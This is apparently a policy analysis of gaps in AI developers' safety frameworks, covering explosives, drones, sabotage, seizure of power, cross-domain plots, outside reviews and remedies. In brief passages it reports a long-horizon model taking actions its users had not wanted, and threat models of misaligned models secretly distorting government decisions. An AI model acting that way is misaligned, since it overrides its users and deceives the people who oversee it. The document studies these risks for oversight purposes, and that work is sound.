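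A threshold doesn't guarantee that the safeguards are switched on, either. Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 that block help with biological weapons, but they did not run on contractors' chats for the next eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report. Outsiders could recognise the lapse as a failure because the company had promised those filters. They would have no published standard for judging whether a model gave too much help with explosives.

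### Explosives, drones and sabotage

The chemical thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic and Google's CBRN level don't apply to ordinary explosives, because a chemical weapon in the legal sense harms people through its toxicity. In late 2025, the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic banned customers from using models to develop weapons, including explosives, and Google's banned help with violent extremism. Under such a policy, a company can train its model to refuse and can close accounts, but the policy doesn't commit it to measuring before release how much a model would help a bomber, or to delaying the release if it would help a lot.

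Whether a drone killing counts as loss of control under OpenAI's definition depends on who controls the drone. The definition includes autonomous conduct that would be murder or assault if a human did it, so it covers a drone that a model flies and uses to kill without supervision. The tiers don't capture this case, because they grade how well a model works alone and how well it deceives people, and a model could be mediocre at both and still be able to guide a weapon. If a person chooses the target and the model helps build or steer the drone, the definition doesn't apply.

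Risk assessments separate physical sabotage from cyberattack by method. In December 2022, attackers damaged two electrical substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and cut power to about 45,000 customers without hacking anything. OpenAI's cyber category covers attacks on critical systems, so a team would test whether a model could cause the same blackout through a computer. Nobody has a duty to test whether it could help people cause one by physical attack. The table marks this route as named in the Code because the Code lists threats to critical infrastructure as an example of a risk that signatories might identify.

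The gap extends beyond these three companies. In METR's December 2025 survey, none of the twelve published frameworks listed explosives, drones or physical sabotage among its main threats. Naver and xAI used the general headings "misuse" and "malicious use", with weapons as examples, so they could cover these routes without naming them. Cohere listed malware and child sexual exploitation, which shows that a company doesn't have to limit its framework to disasters that could kill thousands.

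### The bombings of 2025

On 1 January 2025, a US soldier set off an explosion in a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He died and seven other people had minor injuries. Police said a few days later that he had asked ChatGPT questions, including some about explosives, while preparing the attack. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

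In May 2025, a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber and injured four other people. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program, which they did not name, to research explosives.

In both cases the model seems to have served as a reference source. The public evidence doesn't show whether either man would have failed without it. Two cases also can't show that AI has made bombings more common. Chatbots are so widely used that some attackers will have consulted one for the same reasons as everyone else, and investigators now look for those records.

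The safeguard in Las Vegas was the model's own warning, backed by OpenAI's usage policy. No threshold applied to the subject, and the number of casualties was far below every severity definition in the frameworks and state laws. OpenAI's response amounts to a claim that the model gave little uplift. This is consistent with how the company grades CBRN help, since it places a model that only gathers public information in the lowest tier. But in biology, testers measure before release how much a model helps novices, whereas OpenAI judged this case after the attack, from one man's conversations. A model can also help by ordering scattered facts and answering follow-up questions, so the fact that each piece was public doesn't settle how much the model helped him.

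### Overlooked or set aside

A company that has overlooked a route to mass casualties needs to search more widely. A wider search won't help if the company considered the route and set it aside, so critics then have to argue with its reasons. Outsiders can tell which happened only when the company writes those reasons down.

Some of the gaps are deliberate. OpenAI has explained why it treats nuclear and radiological weapons differently and why it prefers to monitor manipulation after release. Google says it has assessed the risk of its own staff misusing a model and concluded that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now. Commenting on Anthropic's August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) calls the exclusion of cyber from the core threats odd. He understands the argument to be that a cyberattack isn't catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks a company has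 to deal with the risk in practice.

None of the three frameworks explains why it leaves out explosives. The companies have clearly considered them, because their usage policies ban help with explosives, and Anthropic advertised a job that included designing explosives tests. They most likely left explosives out because of the scale of the harm, because models add little, or because existing laws already deal with the risk. How convincing each reason is depends on the framework and the weapon.

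Scale is a good reason for leaving bombings out of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's policy, which cover only the largest harms, but a poor one for OpenAI's compliance framework, where more than 50 deaths are enough to qualify. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people. Google also weakened the argument in April 2026, when it added a lower type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is "significant but not severe". This threshold applies to CBRN attacks and to models that might undermine human control. Google's framework can now cover a chemical attack too small to count as severe, but not a bombing that kills as many people.

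The argument that models add little is stronger for explosives than for drones. Instructions for explosives were in print decades before OpenAI's 2021 baseline. Autonomous drones depend partly on software, and writing software is one of the things current models do best. Grouping drones with bombs as "conventional weapons" could obscure this difference.

Existing law also reduces the danger, because many countries restrict explosives and their ingredients, and police investigate attempts to buy them. These controls are a reason to expect fewer attacks, but they don't explain why one controlled weapon gets a threshold and another doesn't. Governments also restrict dangerous pathogens and toxic chemicals, yet companies still test whether their models could help with biological weapons.

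A company could also exclude a route without anyone deciding to. Andrew Maynard argues on Future of Being Human that the exclusion of less tractable risks such as manipulation "follows from how these institutions define risk". Once staff have agreed that a severe risk means thousands of deaths, they may never consider a bombing that would kill fewer people.

The companies' published procedures make it hard to check which of these happened. Google starts from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and keeps looking for other domains. Anthropic requires each Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers from all its models, to state the criteria used to choose the risks it covers. Neither company promises to list the routes it considered and rejected.

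thezvi's broader objection is that people who pick a few threat models may start to treat them as the only ones that matter. He applies this to Anthropic's eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Preparing for eight known pathways shows little about a ninth, he argues, unless the company had prepared without having those eight in mind, as a student sits an exam without seeing the questions. That is a fair criticism of using the list as proof of safety. It is less damaging to the list's practical purpose, which is to decide what staff should defend against first.

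### Interference with military decisions

The companies cover some ways of interfering with a military decision. Breaking into a command system falls under the cyber thresholds at OpenAI and Google. A model that works inside a government and secretly distorts its decisions falls under loss of control or misalignment. Anthropic expects this danger mainly inside AI companies for now and says it may later extend to systems that governments use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists "decision sabotage within major governments" among its eight pathways and separately assesses Claude Gov, a version of the model for government customers.

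Another possible route to mass casualties is deceiving military officers. The EU's Code covers manipulation aimed at high-stakes decision-makers, which would include a general. Google's manipulation threshold refers to "identified high stakes contexts" without listing them. OpenAI's examples concern public opinion and elections, but its general definition, the strategic distortion of human behaviour, is broad enough to cover deceiving a commander.

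None of these categories covers a model that follows instructions and doesn't deceive anyone, but makes a mistake. Suppose an officer asks a model to summarise reports from radar stations. The model mistakes a training exercise for an attack, and the officer's superiors respond as if the attack were real. Nobody has hacked the system or misused the model, and the model has no hidden aim.

Anthropic's February report had partly covered this case by including "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" among the causes of its sabotage threat. By August, according to thezvi, the company had limited the threat to intentional harm and explicitly excluded honest mistakes. He objects that much of the damage in the Hugging Face incident was incidental, so a company that looks only for deliberate harm could miss events like the one that had just happened.

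Capability thresholds are poorly suited to mistakes. A company applies stronger safeguards as a model becomes more capable, but a less capable model will usually make more errors. A threshold for this route would have to measure how often a model is wrong on a particular task and how heavily people rely on it. The armed forces can measure this better than the developer, because they know how they use the system and much of that information is secret, so a developer has good reason to leave the final judgement to its military customer. But the developer knows more about how its model tends to fail, and none of the four documents specifies who should combine the two kinds of knowledge.

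### Seizure of political power

A person who wants to take or keep power unlawfully usually needs the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, officials and police. If AI systems could do enough of their work, their refusal would be less of an obstacle to a small group seeking power. The harm would begin when people lost the ability to remove their rulers. Mass killing might or might not follow, so a definition based on deaths would apply late, if at all.

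Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that the media and the public pay too little attention to risks such as AI helping companies create or keep monopolies, or politicians using it to tighten their hold on power against opponents. He was speaking as a researcher rather than for the report, but the AI companies' frameworks have a similar gap.

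Of the three companies' frameworks, only Anthropic's mentions the balance of power. Its threshold for automated research covers fields where rapid progress could disrupt that balance, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. In its February report, Anthropic explains that if people kept control of such AI, the acceleration "could disrupt the balance of power both within and between nations". But Anthropic tests only for AI research, on the grounds that current models are probably strongest in this field, that it is easier to assess than the others, and that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other threats. A model crosses the threshold when it could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or when AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to the automation of AI research. Neither result would show whether somebody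 could use the model to seize power.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), for which the company shared non-public material, concludes that the report's argument doesn't adequately support that rating. This finding doesn't mean the risk is high. In a separate proposal for regulation, Anthropic treats automated research more narrowly, as something that could speed up or worsen biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The proposal doesn't list the balance of power among its priorities.

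The people seeking power could also work for the developer, where they might have access to models without the restrictions that customers face. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers across the industry should be able to show that no insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by staff or models.

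Staff assigned to watch for a seizure of power might report to the executives they were supposed to watch. This conflict is less likely with biological risks, where a company's leaders and its testers normally want the same result.

A threshold would also be hard to write. Governments are lawful customers, and a model that helps an elected government run its tax office could help an unelected one identify its opponents. A developer that decided which governments were legitimate would itself exercise a great deal of political power. This is the best argument for leaving the matter to courts, legislatures and voters.

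Google makes a related argument about manipulation. It recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches its manipulation threshold, partly because the harm would arrive more slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning is plausible for propaganda in a country with a free press and independent courts. But anyone seizing power would probably try to weaken those institutions early, so the defence could disappear while the harm was still developing.

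### Where the three-part plot loses its owner

The hypothetical plot combines a break-in, a hazardous material and a deception campaign. It could end up with no owner because the teams don't share their findings, or because no threshold covers the combined result. If it would still have no owner when the teams communicated perfectly, the problem is the missing threshold.

Suppose one person at OpenAI does all the assessments before release. She puts the model in the lowest tier for both cyber and CBRN, and there is no tier for manipulation. She knows everything the teams know, so no information is lost between them. But OpenAI has no rule for combining two low tiers and an ungraded category into one rating. The lapse before release therefore comes from the missing threshold, and more meetings between the teams wouldn't change the rating unless somebody was also allowed to rate the whole plan.

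Without a threshold for the whole plan, a large increase in its chance of success can go unnoticed. In the earlier calculation, the unaided group had a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the plan. If each team raises an alarm only when the model makes the part of the plan it assesses five times as likely to succeed, that chance could rise to almost 125 in 1,000 without an alarm. Real thresholds don't work by multiplying probabilities, but any set of separate limits allows some increase in the combined risk.

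Companies can avoid part of the problem by describing the final harm in a threshold. Anthropic's lower chemical and biological threshold covers obtaining and deploying a weapon as well as creating one. If the plot uses a toxic chemical and could do catastrophic damage, stealing the chemical and deceiving its guards are arguably parts of obtaining and deploying a weapon. The threshold would then cover the whole plan on paper, although Anthropic's automated tests would cover only biology. The threshold wouldn't apply to a plot that used radioactive material or an ordinary explosive.

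Google's CBRN domain covers the development, preparation and execution of a threat, and its critical level depends on expected harm in the reference scenarios. If one of those scenarios includes a break-in and a deception, the CBRN assessors are responsible for the whole plot, even though those two steps belong to other specialists. If no scenario does, Google still treats a model that has reached none of its levels as an acceptable risk, on the grounds that "it should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to serious harm. This is sound only if the levels cover every important path. Google's method could produce a level for the plot, because it starts from a path to harm and is used to identify the smallest set of abilities the path requires. If a path required three modest abilities, the threshold would combine all three. However, each published misuse level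 covers only one domain.

Before OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it requires a document explaining why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. Staff could record the problem there by noting that the low cyber rating assumes attackers won't combine a weak intrusion with help from the model's other capabilities. The framework doesn't require them to do this, and they would need to have thought of the combination.

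After release, the main weakness is the hand-over. The group's requests may arrive weeks apart and from different accounts, and a reviewer who sees the deceptive messages has no reason to connect them with a computer security question that another reviewer saw last month. Under OpenAI's incident plan, staff judge the severity of a possible incident and notify the appropriate teams, but someone has to recognise an incident first, and each request may look too minor to report. A combined threshold would have warned OpenAI that the model could help with the group's plan, but finding the people carrying it out would still require someone to compare alerts across subjects. OpenAI's published account of its incident plan doesn't specify whose job that is.

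## What evidence shows that domain-based assessment misses risks?

Researchers who have compared the companies' safety frameworks find that almost no developer promises to look for dangers outside its own list. This is good evidence about what companies promise, but there is much less evidence that a severe risk has got past a company's domain teams. Nobody appears to have published a test that measured such a miss.

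### Scores for twelve frameworks

The most detailed review comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. It used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, that cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and decides who is in charge.

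The team scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A company got 0% if it hadn't mentioned the subject, 10% if it had barely acknowledged it, and 50% if it had a structured approach with important gaps. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for risk governance and another did the rest, then two colleagues checked all 780 scores for consistency. The team published its quotations and reasoning for every score, so readers can see which scores they disagree with.

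Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are described as aspirational, and low totals are unsurprising in a young industry. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting their rivals' practices.

No company scored above 10% on finding new kinds of risk, so the companies would have almost nothing to borrow from one another. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA said it may test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve described a process for discovering categories of risk it hadn't already thought of.

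Most companies also gave little explanation for their choice of domains. Nine of the twelve monitored between two and four domains, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had left others out. Cohere did say that it had set aside radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it considered the research on them too immature and often lacking in clear threat models.

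OpenAI's 2023 workstream on "unknown unknowns" would probably have scored better on this criterion than the text that replaced it. But if OpenAI ignored the workstream, as one critic believed, a higher score wouldn't have meant that anyone was searching for unknown risks.

### Promises and practice

A review of documents can score a company too low or too high. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed target, in a 2022 research paper. Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for work of this kind unless it appeared in a company's framework, because they couldn't tell whether the company still did it. A company may therefore score too low if its framework leaves out good methods. Companies that break their promises will get too much credit. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without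 a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

The scores also measure whether a company has described a process, not whether the process is good, so a firm could earn a high mark for a yearly search that consists of one short meeting. The scorers also had to use judgement, and other assessors have reached different rankings. Stelling and colleagues put Meta above Google DeepMind, at 21% against 20%, while two other assessments put Google DeepMind clearly ahead, though those also counted things such as safety research and model cards.

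The scores also depend on the choice of criteria, which come from a risk management framework proposed by Siméon Campos and others. Campos also co-wrote the scoring study, and SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The paper discloses both connections, and its published reasoning makes it easier to check for bias.

Despite these limits, leaving a commitment out of a framework has practical consequences. Under California's law, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but if the framework doesn't include a commitment to search for new risks, the company can't be penalised for failing to search. Staff who want time for the search also have no written commitment to cite.

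### Which frameworks have changed since

Stelling and colleagues scored documents from 2025, and several companies have since revised theirs. Anthropic's score was based on version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI also updated its company ratings in July 2026.

The table covers the five companies from the study that the Future of Life Institute also assessed. The second column gives SaferAI's overall score for risk identification. The third summarises what the Future of Life Institute recorded in its Winter 2025 edition about how each company looks for unknown risks.

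| Company | Risk identification score | Ways of finding unknown risks, late 2025 | Changes since |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | Adversarial testing, red-teaming and rewards for reporting flaws | Added a compliance framework in May 2026; announced a rewrite of the main framework in August |
| Anthropic | 26% | No process in the framework, though the company used methods similar to OpenAI's | Rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it by July |
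| Meta | 23% | Workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, followed by new tests | Published more detail on identifying risks |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | A promise to keep assessing whether other domains could produce severe risks | Added a lower type of threshold in April 2026 |
| xAI | 22% | No specific process, though it was developing more realistic tests | Updated its framework |

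The finding about new risks seems a little harsh on Meta. SaferAI's criterion focuses on open-ended red-teaming, whereas Meta's process starts with experts' ideas about what could go wrong. A workshop could identify the conventional bombing or the three-part plot without testing a model, so the workshop deserves some credit as a search for unlisted risks.

The finding probably still holds for Google, which promises to keep looking for other domains much as it did in the version that SaferAI scored at 10% or less. Anthropic's newer rule that each Risk Report must explain its choice of risks should improve its score for justifying its list, but a company can justify its list without searching for risks outside it.

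OpenAI's main framework is still the April 2025 version unless the rewrite has come out, so the finding still applies. SaferAI's 2025 method covered only one framework per company, so it would not count the search processes in OpenAI's compliance framework. SaferAI set aside Anthropic's compliance framework for the same reason.

The finding is less certain for Meta and xAI, whose newer texts may include better search procedures. The Institute's index doesn't cover the other seven companies in the study, so there is no second assessment to compare.

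### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. One of the four indicators in the safety frameworks area is risk identification, which covers whether a company looks for risks systematically through literature reviews, red-teaming and several kinds of threat modelling. The Institute took these four indicators and the evidence for them from SaferAI, but left the grading to a panel of seven outside experts.

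For safety frameworks, the panel gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Panel members graded whole areas and could weight the indicators as they liked, so there is no separate grade for risk identification. They mainly criticized the frameworks for missing numerical thresholds, weak independent auditing and unclear authority over decisions. Fixing these problems would not necessarily close the gaps in a company's list of domains.

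The Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it didn't consider Anthropic's July policy. It relies mainly on public information and can't verify what companies tell it. Five of the nine companies answered its survey. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, came last. It told AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

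### Capability tests as a substitute for risk

Other researchers have criticised the tests themselves. American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable. AI companies instead rely on capability thresholds.

A model's abilities can make a harm possible, but the chance of that harm also depends on who wants to cause it and how well others can stop them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a literature review led from the University of Oxford, argues that capability thresholds often neglect these factors. Tests of a model's performance may miss some risks entirely, such as those to fundamental rights.

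The Oxford review also finds that companies pay less systematic attention to what a model can access and where people use it. The same model poses different dangers in a chat window and inside a supplier's ordering system. Ziosi and colleagues class this neglect as an implementation failure, which means specialists broadly agree on what companies should do, but companies aren't doing it.

They treat interactions between risks, and risks nobody has thought of, as a harder problem because the standard methods don't work well on them. For example, engineers use a fishbone diagram to work back from an accident to its possible causes. This works better for a failed pump than for a race between companies, where each company's decisions change what the others do. Published catalogues of AI risks can reduce blind spots, but they can also seem more complete than they are. A developer could adopt a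 much longer list of risks and still miss how they interact.

The review maps unsolved problems and describes itself as illustrative. It can't show how often a company's tests miss something or how much harm would follow.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They argue that a capability test doesn't measure risk directly, because harm depends on a series of steps involving attackers, targets and defences. Testing each ability separately leaves out how these affect one another, so it can overstate risk as well as understate it. For example, a model with an alarming biology score may add little danger if attackers can't get the materials.

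Jackson and colleagues also criticise the mathematical models that are meant to improve on capability tests. Most of these models assume that the steps of an attack are independent, but a language model's abilities tend to improve together, so one that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. The estimate for the three-part plot also depended heavily on the assumption of independence.

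Correcting for such links takes much more work as the number of estimates grows. A model with five estimates has ten pairs that might be linked, and one with ten has 45. Experts would have to judge many of these links with little data. Jackson and colleagues warn that the extra detail can make a result look more accurate than it is.

The workshop paper also notes that analysts can model only a small share of the possible scenarios, so their totals may be underestimates, and that there are no objective criteria for how many scenarios are enough. Coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, which has well-developed catalogues of attack methods. The paper deals only with cyber, CBRN and parts of loss of control, so it supports the claim that assessors can miss risks inside the usual domains but provides little evidence about routes to harm outside them.

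The four reviews agree partly because they share people and material. Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI helped write the scoring study, the Oxford review and the workshop paper. Robert Trager helped write the Oxford review and sits on the Future of Life Institute's panel, which uses SaferAI's indicators. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among four separate teams would be, though the overlap doesn't make their criticisms wrong.

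### The search for a direct measurement

To measure a missed cross-domain risk, testers would have to show that a model passes every domain test and still makes a plan that combines several domains much more likely to succeed. No published test or exercise appears to have shown this.

The closest work is a set of models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that Jackson and colleagues describe. The models split each attack into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their success at each step and the damage. In these models, AI increases the danger of different attacks in different ways, sometimes by giving attackers new abilities and sometimes by letting them attack more often or bringing in less skilled people. The models show how small gains can combine, but the estimates of AI's effect rest on expert judgement, some of it simulated by language models,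 and all the steps are in the cyber domain.

The Hugging Face incident crossed several of OpenAI's risk categories, but OpenAI was already testing for the main ability involved. The incident is therefore better evidence of poor monitoring and communication than of a missing domain.

Deaths that people have linked to AI provide another kind of evidence. The Future of Life Institute added indicators for major safety incidents and military use to its 2026 index, and the companies' frameworks have no threshold for either subject. The index reports a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots made by companies including OpenAI and Google encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. The deaths happened one at a time, so they wouldn't meet a definition based on 50 deaths in a single incident. Ordinary product safety teams may also be responsible for preventing such deaths.

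The military case involves more deaths. The Institute describes how journalists asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children during the campaign against Iran. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, and that the use didn't cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

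That number of deaths is more than twice the figure in the state laws, but a strike that people direct with conventional weapons isn't one of the three causes the laws cover. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also set no threshold for helping armed forces choose targets. It isn't clear, though, that the model contributed to the strike. The case shows that companies sell models for uses their frameworks don't test, but it doesn't show that testing would have prevented any deaths.

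The lack of a recorded cross-domain disaster isn't strong evidence that the risk is small. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which may favour events that attract public attention. Jackson and colleagues add that public records of software flaws usually don't say whether AI played a part. If a group used a chatbot for minor tasks in a plot, investigators might never record the plot as an AI incident.

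### The case for keeping the lists short

A defender of the current approach can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that the listed domains contain most of the severe risk. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are on the lists because many experts think they could do the most damage. On this view, improving the tests for those domains is more important than adding new domains.

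A survey of 272 experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives this argument some support. The experts judged 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons. Two of the five they rated most severe correspond closely to the companies' lists: AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The other three were competitive dynamics, the centralisation of power, and false or misleading information.

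The weapons category in the survey is broader than the companies' domains. It includes autonomous weapons and explosives as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so its high rating isn't evidence that companies were right to leave out drones and bombs. But testers can't measure competition between companies or countries in a model before release. MIT notes that safeguards on models may not be enough for problems of this kind, so a high rating doesn't always mean that developers need a new domain.

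The survey's probabilities are less useful than its ranking. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current practices continue. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a harm as hard to measure as the collapse of democratic norms. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least about 85%. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but the figure suggests that the experts interpreted "catastrophe" very broadly, overestimated the risks, or both.

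The other argument for short lists of domains is that there aren't enough experts. Participants in the workshop run by Jackson and colleagues said that few people know a field deeply, and even fewer also understand AI development. A new domain needs a threat model, tests and people who can interpret the results. If a company adds a domain without these, it may report a reassuring result that means very little. Assessments of chemical weapons risk already come close to this because they have so few tests of their own.

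This argument is weaker than it seems, because specialists aren't interchangeable, and hiring an explosives expert doesn't take a virologist away from biology. But the new expert would still compete with the biology team for engineers, computing time and the few weeks before a release, so adding several domains at once could make all the tests worse.

The scarcity of experts is a better argument against adding domains than against searching for missing ones. The criterion on which all twelve companies scored 10% or less requires only a process for noticing new risks. A company could search for new risks, reject every candidate and keep its existing list. The search would still take time from people who understand several fields, and the workshop's participants suggest that these people are the hardest to find.

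## What organisational remedies have been proposed or tried?

Developers and governments have tried several remedies for the gaps between domains, but most of them spread information about risks without making anyone responsible for harms that cross domains. Of the remedies in daily use, OpenAI's safety cases, written arguments that a piece of work is safe enough to go ahead, come closest to assigning that responsibility. So far OpenAI applies them to training and research, not to model releases.

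Even if teams share their results, someone needs the job of judging the whole plan. In the invented three-part plot, an assessor who knew every team's results would still have passed the model. The table sorts the remedies by whether they create that job and by how far anyone has used them.

| Remedy | Does it make someone responsible for a cross-domain harm? | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
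| Standing search for unlisted risks | Only if someone has to take on each finding | Partial versions at OpenAI and Meta |
| One executive or committee over all domains | In general, but rarely for a particular harm | Used on releases at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Risk Reports | No | Anthropic, February and August 2026 |
| Safety cases | Yes, for whatever the case covers | OpenAI, in research and training |
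| Protection by stage | Partly, for harm done by a model acting alone | OpenAI |
| Central risk function with independent audit | Yes | Common in banking; no known published results from an AI developer |
| US TRAINS task force | No | Set up in 2024; no well-known public results |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Tests models before release, mainly by subject |
| EU Code's search beyond its named risks | Yes, inside the company | Applies to signatories; no confirmed new risk |
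| Embedded outside evaluators | No | Began in October and November 2026 |
| Maynard's tools | Yes | No known use at a large AI developer |

### A standing search for unlisted risks

A company can give a small group the permanent task of looking for severe harms that no team covers. The group collects ideas from experts, incidents and odd test results, and writes down how each harm could happen. It then assigns each harm to a team or records why it rejected it. If the group skips that last step, the harms on its list still have no team responsible for them.

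OpenAI planned a search for new risk categories in 2023 and later dropped it, and Meta holds workshops with experts. OpenAI has plenty of material to search, since its risk assessments already draw on literature reviews, market analyses, monitoring of released models and investigations of serious incidents. But its compliance framework doesn't identify anyone whose job is to search that material for new categories.

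Some of the best evidence for open-ended searching comes from OpenAI staff using a model before its release. In 2026 the company gave a few of them access to a model trained to work for long periods on hard problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take actions that its users hadn't wanted. According to Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026), OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests, and then restored limited access.

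OpenAI now does some of this deliberately. *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes three methods: fixed tests for known failures, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke another model into misbehaving. The last two can find failures that nobody has written a test for, though employees using a model for mathematics are unlikely to come across a way to kill fifty people. All three methods are designed to detect a model that misbehaves, but the model in the three-part plot does exactly what its users ask.

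A search that could find the plot would have to start from what people might want to do. It needn't take much time, since eight specialists meeting for half a day every quarter would use 16 working days a year in total. The larger share of the work would come later, because each harm the group accepts will need a threat model and tests. The group might also never think of this plot. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* that developers explain how their process finds new risks and what each technique contributes. With such an explanation, outsiders could at least see whether a company had invited anyone who knows about explosives or power grids.

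### One person or committee for the whole picture

International risk management standards such as ISO 31000 give a company's top managers final responsibility for risk, so that the people who set its priorities know the risks. They also separate managing risk from overseeing it. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often assign responsibility to a particular post or committee, but that most of the developers' frameworks are unclear about whether the post or committee gets enough staff and money.

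OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership, which makes the decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee may have more power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed parts of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says the committee supposedly has an effective right to approve the company's actions, including the power to halt releases. OpenAI's published framework gives the committee less power than that. If the committee does have this power, it could stop a release because of a harm that fits no category, even if no threshold had been crossed, though someone would still have to bring the harm to its attention.

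At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, all have a say over large advances in capability. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi counts these veto points among the few parts of the policy that seem to matter most, though he reads the document as a plan rather than a set of commitments.

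An executive who is responsible for every risk can't claim that the three-part plot was somebody else's job. That gives the executive a reason to look for it, though a weak one, because someone with so many risks to cover has little time for each. A company could strengthen the arrangement with a rule that any harm no team accepts within two weeks belongs to the executive until someone takes it. The frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published contain no such rule.

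The evidence that a single responsible person helps is mixed. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats, although the company had a scaling officer throughout. Having an officer with broad responsibility did not expose the fault, which was in one technical setting. The arrangement costs little money, but it relies heavily on one person's judgement, and an executive who also wants to launch products has a reason to reject awkward findings.

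A new committee can also have a narrower job than its name suggests. In December 2025, OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council, which it described as an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners. Such a council adds to the expertise the company already has in one domain, rather than helping it assess harms that fall between domains.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that each report should show how the models' abilities, the threat models and the safeguards fit together, and assess the overall level of risk. The company changed its approach partly because its old thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the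 results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

Rating a risk is more flexible than checking whether a model has crossed a threshold, because assessors who think two modest abilities are dangerous together can raise the rating and explain why. Anthropic's August 2026 report also sets out its argument on misalignment as numbered claims, one of which is that "Threat modeling is sufficient". Few developers state outright that their list of pathways is long enough. Doing so gives critics a specific claim to challenge, as thezvi did when he objected to Anthropic's eight pathways.

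If Anthropic had to defend the same claim for every possible misuse of its models, a reviewer could offer the three-part plot as a counterexample. Anthropic would then have to add the plot or explain why it could leave it out. As things stand, the plot would probably come up only if it used a chemical or biological weapon, because those are the weapons for which Anthropic's policy sets thresholds.

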